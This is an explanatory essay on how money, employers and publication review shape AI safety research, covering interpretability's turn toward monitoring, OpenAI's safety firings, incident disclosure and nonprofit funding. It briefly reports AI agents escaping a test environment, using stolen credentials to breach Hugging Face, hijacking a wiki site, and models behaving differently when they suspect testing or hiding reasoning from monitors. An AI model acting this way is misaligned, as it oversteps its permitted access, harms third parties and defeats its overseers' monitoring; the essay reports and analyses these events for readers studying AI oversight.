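A second dispute followed within weeks. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the different risks. Constantin considered this dangerous because no single team had an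 overview of all the risks any more. But a specialist in biology may do better work among other specialists than in a general risk team, and nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which effect is larger.

By mid-August the company had lost Heidecke, Achiam, its head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The company was also preparing to go public and replacing executives on the business side, so not all of these departures were about safety. They still make it risky for a researcher considering a job there to rely on one manager's promise.

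### Safety research that also improves the product

Companies find it easier to fund safety research when it also improves their models. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers who worried that AI would misunderstand what people want did much to develop the method, which later helped turn a program that only continued text into ChatGPT.

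The same overlap exists today. Anthropic's Alignment team studies the risks of AI models, but also develops the data and methods that train Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and works on the personality of the assistant that customers talk to. Researchers on such a team can see their ideas reach millions of users, and can get computing power for them without arguing that safety should come before revenue.

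This arrangement works well as long as making a model safer also makes it more useful. For example, customers want a model that admits when it doesn't know something, so the company will pay to develop a training method for that. If the model also needed to refuse some long tasks because nobody can supervise them properly, customers would like it less, and the researcher would have to argue for the refusals on safety grounds alone.

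Companies also fund research that doesn't improve their products, especially when their own policies require it before a release. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and whether the model could speed up AI research. About thirty pages deal with loss of control. Testing for these risks takes expert staff and a lot of model access, and a company that has promised to do it can't easily cancel it. But the researchers have to work to the release schedule and focus on risks the company has already written into its policy.

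### Interpretability, from explanation to monitoring

For years, interpretability seemed to be an exception, a long-term project that companies supported generously even though it had little commercial use. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer a model by identifying its parts and explaining how they work together to produce an answer.

Anthropic began interpretability research when it was founded in 2021. Chris Olah, one of its founders, had started this work earlier at Google and OpenAI. Anthropic introduces its interpretability papers by saying of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The team started with tiny models, found readable structure in a somewhat larger one in 2023, and in 2024 applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

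The method uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder. As a model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A single number rarely stands for a single idea, because the model stores more ideas than it has numbers. The autoencoder tries to rewrite the list, x, as a sum of entries from a much longer dictionary. Each entry dᵢ is a direction in the model's activity and each fᵢ records how strongly it is present. Training looks for the dictionary that minimises

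‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The left-hand term measures how much of the original activity the sum fails to reproduce. The right-hand term, weighted by λ, penalises using many entries at once. If this works, each entry corresponds to something a person can name. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its strength, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. The researchers hoped to one day find entries for deception in the same way and trace how a model came to deceive.

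Interpretability spread well beyond Anthropic, and people disagree about why. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". On this view, Anthropic's preferences shaped what researchers elsewhere worked on because funders shared them. University advisers then had their own reasons to join in, which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

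Hendrycks objects to the research itself because a large neural network, like the weather or a brain, may have no explanation in terms of its parts that is short enough for a person to follow. He prefers to start from a trait such as honesty and look for the overall pattern of activity that goes with it. He helped develop that approach, so he is criticising a competing method, though his objection could still be right.

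His claim about grantmakers is harder to check. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is a joint agenda for the field by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits, and universities including Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. Such a broad group could reflect common funding, or a field that many people found promising and academics could afford to join. A history of grants and of when each group took up the subject would help distinguish these explanations, but neither Hendrycks's remark nor the joke about pizza provides one.

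Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the first to change course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith (2025) and seven co-authors, including the team's leader, Neel Nanda, announced that over the previous year the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would choose problems that directly affect whether very capable AI turns out well and where its skills gave it an advantage, and it would measure progress by trying its methods on practical tasks.

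The team had already published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. In one test, it tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A linear probe, a simple tool that learns a weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples, did better than methods based on the autoencoder's dictionary. This was a bad sign because the dictionary was supposed to make the model's knowledge easier to use.

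Nanda gave a more encouraging example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Without a complete explanation of the model, researchers were able to find patterns of internal activity connected with this suspicion and suppress them to see how the model would act without it.

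Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the interpretability team had mainly been working on a long-term effort to understand models fully, but had moved over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing, and on finding out why unwanted behaviour occurs. It still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

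Google's accidental penalty helps explain the urgency. If models increasingly do things without mentioning them, reading their reasoning will catch less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Methods that inspect models' internal activity directly could catch some of what reading their reasoning misses.

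### Why the interpretability teams changed direction

There are three plausible explanations for these shifts: commercial pressure, a belief that very powerful AI is near, and disappointing results.

Commercial pressure has grown. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from it, and that this would probably be different now. Anthropic's new priorities also make commercial sense. A company whose model has attacked somebody's computers needs to explain how that happened, and a working monitor helps to reassure customers. The two teams didn't mention pressure from managers among their reasons, but few employees would do so in a post about their employer's research.

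Still, commercial pressure alone doesn't explain much about the teams' choices. Neither team switched to making its company's chatbot more popular. Anthropic had also sold Claude for years while funding the ambitious version of the research, so the need for revenue can't by itself explain a change in 2026.

The expectation that very capable AI will arrive soon explains the new deadlines better. A team that limits itself to results within 18 months presumably thinks later results would be worth much less. DeepMind's team also considered the arrival of very capable AI when it chose its problems. But a belief that time is short doesn't by itself count against reverse-engineering. If the researchers had thought they were a year from success, that belief would have been a reason to put more people on it.

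That leaves the research results as an explanation. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to obtain, but translating internal activity into ordinary text has proved workable. DeepMind's negative tests are consistent with this, as are the views of Hendrycks, who runs a nonprofit with no model to sell. Some of the people who changed their minds also had good reason to want the ambitious programme to succeed. Lindsey, Nanda and two of Nanda's co-authors on the DeepMind post, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, had reputations invested in the field and had all helped to write its agenda of open problems in January 2025.

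The effects of results and timelines on a team's choice of research are hard to separate because they multiply. Suppose a team gives full reverse-engineering a 30% chance of success within five years. If it then decides there is only a 50% chance that the answer will arrive in time to matter, the chance of useful success falls to 15%. If poor results also cut the chance of success from 30% to 10%, the chance of useful success falls to 5%. A monitor that will probably work next year then looks much better, though either change alone might not have been enough to make the team choose it.

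Reverse-engineering probably declined mainly because its results were disappointing, and short timelines are probably why neither team waited for them to improve. Commercial pressure may have had more influence on what replaced it. Many kinds of safety research could produce useful results within 18 months, but a company has more reason to assign engineers to those that also help it investigate its own incidents or monitor its own models. If Anthropic cuts back the basic research it kept even though that research is producing good results, commercial pressure will look like a more important cause than it does now.

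Companies support research on reverse-engineering models less than they did in 2024, but researchers can still build on publicly released tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original measures how small changes in the activations would affect what comes later, and averages this over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, measures each group separately and learns to ignore the groups that give poor readings. Ayonrinde developed it through Anthropic's fellowship programme and released the code, with a demonstration on Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A doctoral student can therefore use the tool, but only Anthropic's staff and people it gives access to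 can check whether it works as well on the newest Claude.

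## What limits what company safety researchers can publish and say?

Researchers at an AI company can study models that nobody outside it can see, but they need the company's permission to publish what they find. They also sign confidentiality agreements, and many own shares in the company. Both can affect what they say to colleagues, outside evaluators and the public.

### One paper's route through review

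AI companies rarely describe their review procedures, but former employees have outlined them. Suppose a team finds that a short, odd-looking prompt makes its company's newest chatbot break a safety rule in 30% of attempts, but works on a rival's chatbot only 5% of the time. The draft paper contains the prompt, both success rates, conversations in which real users found the trick by accident, and an explanation that depends on how the company trained the model.

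The team's manager would normally read the draft first and ask whether the result is right. Then it goes to people who don't do research. At OpenAI, according to a former employee who spoke to Transformer, these were policy, communications and legal staff. If everyone must agree, the paper has to wait for the slowest reviewer. Security staff may want to wait until the company has blocked the prompt. A lawyer may object to including users' conversations, or to the passage on training, which rivals could copy. Communications staff may worry about a headline with "30%" in it, and policy staff about a legislator who quotes it.

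Objections about security, misuse and privacy usually concern a detail. The team can wait two weeks for a fix, leave out the exact prompt and summarise the conversations, and readers still learn that the chatbot has the weakness. An objection about reputation concerns the finding itself, so the team can satisfy it only by removing the 30% figure or making it vaguer. Asking a reviewer what change would be enough therefore helps tell the two kinds apart, though not always. Some results, such as a reliable way to make a model design a pathogen, have no safe version, and a reviewer who fears embarrassment can present that fear as a security concern.

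Competitive reasons for withholding information are harder to classify. A company has an ordinary right to keep secret a training method it paid to develop, and some safety researchers would want it kept secret anyway to avoid speeding up the company's rivals. But leaving out the rival's 5% protects sales and deprives customers of a comparison they could use.

The former OpenAI employee also told Transformer that there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussing its downsides. Such a difference can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. If researchers wrote 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable papers, and reviewers cleared 90 of the favourable ones and 45 of the others, two-thirds of the published papers would be favourable.

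Researchers who expect their company to refuse publication may never start the project. Suppose a researcher has time for one six-month study. She thinks a safe topic has an 80% chance of clearance and a sensitive topic 30%, but that the sensitive paper would be twice as useful if published. If the safe paper's usefulness is 1, its expected value is 0.8 and the sensitive paper's is 0.6, so she picks the safe topic. Reviewers never see a paper on the sensitive topic, and the company can truthfully report that it turns down few papers. She might still choose the sensitive topic if she cared mainly about changing the company's own model, since colleagues can act on unpublished results.

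### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research through stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper should be published. One researcher there could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

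According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A wish to protect Google's reputation would explain the first decision. The second is odd, because bad news about OpenAI might have helped Google. Perhaps managers didn't want to look hostile, or feared that OpenAI would do the same to them. Withholding the work kept a warning from users of both companies' models.

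These reports concern AI research in general, and seven people's recollections can't show how often the rules stopped a safety paper. DeepMind has also published some awkward safety results, including disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders and, in 2026, a report that it had accidentally penalized a model's reasoning. The embargo could still do damage in areas where findings quickly go out of date.

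Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on harm that AI might do to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, departed in September 2025. In a farewell message quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

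OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the company should act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes, according to Briefly's summary of the same article. A company whose product may put people out of work can reasonably be asked to work on remedies, but it can do so and still publish its estimate of the damage. Outsiders need that estimate to judge whether the remedies are large enough. This case involves economists rather than safety researchers, so it shows only that OpenAI staff in a neighbouring field met the same preference for good news that the former employee described. Miles Brundage, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for very capable AI, also gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving in 2024.

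Cunningham now works at METR, an outside evaluator (METR, *Tom Cunningham*). Researchers there sometimes still need a company's approval to publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation. OpenAI had shared sensitive information, so it had a fair reason to check the post for secrets. But OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims, and those assessments are less convincing if its communications staff can reject the wording.

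### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and the law

An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't reveal private information, such as how the company trains its models, but can still call the company reckless and cite public facts as evidence. A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism, so it can forbid the employee from saying this even when the facts are public.

From 2019 or earlier until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Few outsiders knew about this, because the agreements also required signers to keep the terms secret. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024 and later shared details with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. After Piper published her report in May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised,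 and the company released most former employees from the ban on criticising it.

The following month, a group of current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved legal activity. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted staff to be free to go public if those channels failed. OpenAI pointed to two internal channels, its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

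Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman about how the company protects whistleblowers and guards against conflicts of interest, to help them decide whether the federal government should intervene. Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practice itself.

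California then passed SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law itself. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but they don't have to be right. The law limits "catastrophic" to events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a finding that a chatbot makes users dependent would probably not qualify.

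Whether the law protects a researcher's warning depends on whom she tells as well as on the danger. If an engineer has good reason to think that her company is about to release a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, the company can't lawfully fire her for telling the attorney general, but she probably has no protection if she tells METR or a newspaper. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, explained this limit in a post quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. His view has some merit, since any group could call itself a safety organisation and collect trade secrets. But government offices may lack the expertise to judge a technical warning quickly, and the independent organisation that the 2024 letter asked for was meant to supply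 that expertise.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the company's worst incident of the year. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the hack, and Wang was a programme manager (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

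A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee that the company had pointed to in 2024. OpenAI responded with public statements and an internal memo, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

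| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | The three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", more than once | OpenAI told Korbak it was how he communicated with METR, Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email |
| What they did | Mishandled information in ways that went beyond work with an outside evaluator, in "a significant breach of trust" | Korbak and Balesni kept to their jobs and the rules of the time; Wang had received the email access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it |
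| Role of safety concerns | None: the company does not fire people for raising concerns | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests |
| Future of outside evaluation | The company is finalising contracts with outside assessors | OpenAI may use the dismissals to end or narrow METR's access |

Some of the researchers' claims are specific enough to check. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's IT department should have a record of her requests. Balesni, who was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and checked with his managers. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and didn't tell him which messages were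 the problem.

Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their work. They had also heard rumours inside the company about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never put that allegation to them. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which the company would have a strong security reason to protect.

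OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared, with whom, or which rules they broke. An employer can have good reasons not to, such as protecting former staff's privacy and keeping the information secret, but outsiders then can't check the charge. METR declined to comment to NPR. To settle the dispute, someone would need to see the written rules in force at the time and the messages and documents, and to know whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs.

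Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. An employee could easily break a rule in good faith under those conditions, and a manager who found that employee troublesome could enforce the rule more strictly than usual. No public evidence shows that this happened.

In an earlier case with some of the same features, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in 2024 after he shared a document with people outside the company. By his account, he had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign and had written a memo criticising the company's security. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi stresses that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

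The 2026 dismissals may make other staff more cautious, whichever account is right. A colleague who doesn't know which message led to Korbak's dismissal may send fewer messages to METR, including useful ones. So far, the evidence for this concern comes mainly from the three dismissed employees, who also describe a company where people disagreed openly. That summer, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the three employees' letter, including one to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would reassure nervous researchers more than another statement that the company welcomes debate.

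### How equity can bias a judgement

Money can influence a safety judgement without anyone giving an order. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which is shares or options whose value depends on the company's. Suppose a researcher with $2 million in shares is deciding whether an ambiguous test result should delay a release. If a delay would lower the share price by 5%, she would lose $100,000. Even if she never thinks about that sum, it may lead her to run one more test before reporting a concern, or to write "limited evidence" where someone without equity would have written "evidence".

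Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, discussed this problem publicly when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. He accepted that equity created a real conflict of interest, because it could bias what employees believe about a risk and tempt those who saw the risk clearly to do what was best for shareholders. He decided to take the equity anyway, at least at first, because he could give much of the money away and because he valued security, freedom and the ability to help his family. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, and to give up the equity if he later thought the conflict too serious.

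One critic argued that people who judge whether a model is safe should first make sure they won't lose a fortune if the answer is no. An Anthropic employee replied that they had hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing internally for something costly to the company. The employee thought other pressures, such as colleagues' opinions and the comfort of a stable, high-status job, mattered far more. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

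The employee is probably right that equity is one pressure among several, since a researcher paid only in cash can still fear losing her job. But that is a poor reason to accept another conflict of interest, especially for senior people. If the researcher's report has a 1% chance of delaying the release, her expected loss is $1,000. An executive with the same holding who makes the decision alone risks the full $100,000, and executives usually hold much more. The case for giving up equity is therefore strongest for people who approve releases or write the safety assessments behind them. A company could replace their equity with the same amount in cash, an option Carlsmith discussed, so that they wouldn't take a large pay cut to do safety work.

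Employees who pledge their shares to charity give up the personal gain but may care just as much about the share price, because a higher price means more money for the cause. Anthropic also adds to some employees' donations, contributing up to three dollars for every dollar given by relatively early staff.

### What companies disclose about their own failures

Companies do publish findings that make them look bad. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks. The company's pre-release tests had missed these failures, and it paused access to the model after they appeared in limited internal use. Two weeks later, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended limits of a test. By October it had alerted more than 100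 organisations to "misaligned agent activity", according to Nolan. Anthropic also published accounts in 2026 of Claude models breaking into outside systems during security tests, and judged the behaviour misaligned.

These disclosures are evidence that companies don't suppress everything unfavourable, but some required more candour than others. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate a break-in, and a testing partner that finds a problem already knows about it, so those problems might not have stayed secret for long. OpenAI's staff could more easily have kept quiet about failures in internal use, as could Google's about the accidental penalty. Both companies also had something to gain from disclosure, since each could present the failure together with what it had learned.

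In other cases OpenAI was slow to disclose incidents. Its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might be using other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards. Congressman Greg Casar complained that the company had also failed to tell him what happened to the credentials and data its models took in the Hugging Face hack. He noted that METR still listed it as an open question whether the hack was part of a broader pattern.

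Companies also often choose when to publish routine safety information. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. A spokesperson called it "forthcoming" on 2 April 2025, but Google had still not published it a week later. OpenAI published the equivalent document for its Deep Research model weeks after release.

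The number of incidents a company discloses can't show how many it withholds. A company that publishes ten may have had ten or a hundred, and one that looks harder for problems will have more to publish. Incidents discovered by outsiders offer a better test. If outsiders found ten and the company had already disclosed six of them, it might seem to disclose about 60% of its incidents. That estimate would probably be too high, because outsiders tend to find incidents that leave traces on other people's systems, which are the hardest to hide, and rarely find failures that stay inside the company.

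Reports to government fill only part of this gap. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Independent evaluators with access inside the company could do more. METR and Redwood Research had six days to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and in September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. With that access, they could compare the company's internal incident records with what it has published. The public would learn the result only if the contract let the evaluators report it without the company's approval.

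## What do nonprofit safety groups depend on, and how does it steer their work?

Nonprofit safety groups have no product to protect, so their researchers can usually publish without a lawyer or a communications team reading the paper first. But they depend on a handful of donors for most of their money. The groups that evaluate frontier models also depend on AI companies, which can refuse to show them anything.

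### One main funder

Coefficient Giving mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient's technical safety team made about $40 million in grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, according to Julian Hazell, who works there. Coefficient also funds policy groups, so the $205 million that Transformer counted over roughly the same period is probably too low.

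Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Many organisations got about 80% of their budget from it. The other funders are much smaller. They include Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.

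Few people decide where this money goes. In late November 2025 Coefficient's technical team had three grant investigators, each of whom would have handled about $47 million if they had split the year's grants equally. Hazell estimated that between 30 and 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Tyler John, who used to work at Coefficient, said that promising proposals regularly waited too long or failed because nobody had time to assess them. An overworked grantmaker can approve a familiar team working on a familiar problem fairly quickly, but needs much more time to assess a stranger with an odd idea. That probably favours established groups even when the grantmaker would like to fund something new.

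A whole subject can lose its funding when one funder changes its mind. Todd wrote that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, including research on whether digital minds could have experiences, many Republican-leaning think tanks, and organisations tied to the online "rationalist" community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each decision may have been sensible, but Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. If donors considered only expected benefit, they would fund those projects until the gap closed. The estimate is hard to check, and it helps Coefficient recruit other donors, but it suggests that what Good Ventures is willing to fund has a large effect on which work gets money.

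### How grants are won and renewed

In February 2025 Coefficient invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. It listed 21 research areas and asked applicants to start with a description of at most 300 words. If a grantmaker likes the description, they typically ask for a full proposal and a budget, question the applicant, consult a few researchers and write a recommendation for someone more senior to approve. A list like this shows newcomers what the funder wants. But researchers whose ideas aren't on it have to do more than explain them in 300 words, because they must first persuade the funder that the list is incomplete.

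The need to renew grants puts more pressure on a group's choice of problem. Suppose a new group receives a one-year grant and spends the first two months hiring. It applies for renewal in month eight, because a decision may take three months and staff need some warning if the answer is no. By then it has only six months of work to show. That is enough time to test a known weakness on the latest models, but developing a theory of why models have the weakness might take two years. With a three-year grant on the same schedule, the group would have 30 months to work before reapplying.

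Restricted grants pay for a specified project, so a group may need the funder's permission to change direction. Suppose a group has money to test whether models can help to design a pathogen, and its staff notice that the models behave differently when a task looks like a test. They may need permission to follow up that more interesting finding. Funders have good reasons to restrict grants, such as making sure that the work gets done. US law also limits what some funders can support. A private foundation like Good Ventures can't pay for political campaigns and can do very little to support lobbying.

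Shared beliefs can steer research even when grants carry no conditions. For example, a funder who thinks a ten-year project has a 20% chance of finishing before AI transforms the world will value it less than a third as much as a funder who thinks the chance is 70%. If most funders hold the first view, researchers learn to propose two-year projects, and funders rarely see a good ten-year proposal. Similar agreement between funders and researchers may have helped interpretability grow.

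### What patient funding did in biology

The best evidence that the terms of a grant change the research comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared two funding schemes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, usually pays for a defined project for three to five years, and its reviewers want to see preliminary results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction. Its first renewal review is fairly lenient, and scientists it later drops get two more years of reduced funding.

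The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group, and compared how each scientist's output changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39%, and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also moved into new topics more often and had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before the appointment. The increase in both hits and flops is consistent with their taking bigger risks.

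HHMI chose scientists who seemed likely to do bold work, though, and a comparison based on their earlier records can't fully remove that selection effect. It also gave them generous budgets and prestige, so the study can't separate the effect of patience from the effects of money and prestige.

The numbers may not carry over to AI safety for several other reasons. The HHMI scientists ran established university laboratories, while many people at safety nonprofits are in their first research job, and a beginner might do less well with five years of freedom. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a result made any AI system safer. And a funder who expects AI to transform the world in three years has little use for a scheme that takes eight years to produce results. Still, the study makes it plausible that longer, looser grants to proven safety researchers would produce more unusual work,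 though funders would have to accept more failures.

### Groupthink, or the only people willing to pay?

Critics of this funding system worry that funders, researchers and company employees know each other too well. Transformer reported that many are friends, housemates or couples, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One of its examples is METR, whose founder and several researchers came from frontier companies. METR has also hired former employees of Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The same group of donors funds much of the training of new researchers, including the MATS fellowship.

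Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good per dollar. If the donors are wrong about which risks matter, newcomers may learn the same mistake in a training programme the donors funded, and then apply to them for grants. Someone who thinks the whole approach is misguided is unlikely to apply, so the donors may not hear that objection from anyone they take seriously.

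The reply is that hardly anyone else would have paid for this work. Coefficient gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, when AI safety was still a fringe subject, and federal agencies have shown little interest since. People rarely spend millions on reducing a risk they don't believe in, so the first funders were bound to share the researchers' beliefs.

That explains how the field came to have so few funders, but it doesn't show that their choices were good. A better test is whether the groups that depend on them publish results that contradict the funders' expectations. METR did so in 2025. Many people around it expected AI to speed up software development, but in its randomised trial of 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Transformer's article is a smaller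 example, since it criticised Coefficient's circle by name even though Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. So the charge is wrong if it means that dependent groups never publish unwelcome findings. The charge that too few of them study other kinds of risk is harder to answer, because there is no record of projects that nobody proposed.

### The collapse of FTX

Relying on a few donors is also risky because they can run out of money. In February 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund, which by September had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Bankman-Fried was later found guilty of fraud.

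Some people had left their jobs to start safety organisations with FTX money, or in the hope of getting it. Funding then fell back to roughly its earlier level, with more groups competing for it. Even a group with two years of salaries in the bank could have faced a shortfall if the money had come from FTX. The Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In 2023 the people handling FTX's bankruptcy sought information about $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety.

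### Donations from Anthropic staff

A much larger sum may now come from people at a single AI company. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Forbes estimated that each owned just over 1.8% of the company. At the $380 billion valuation that investors set in February 2026, the pledges come to about $38 billion. Each further $100 billion of value would add about $10 billion if the founders' stakes stayed the same. Other employees have made pledges too.

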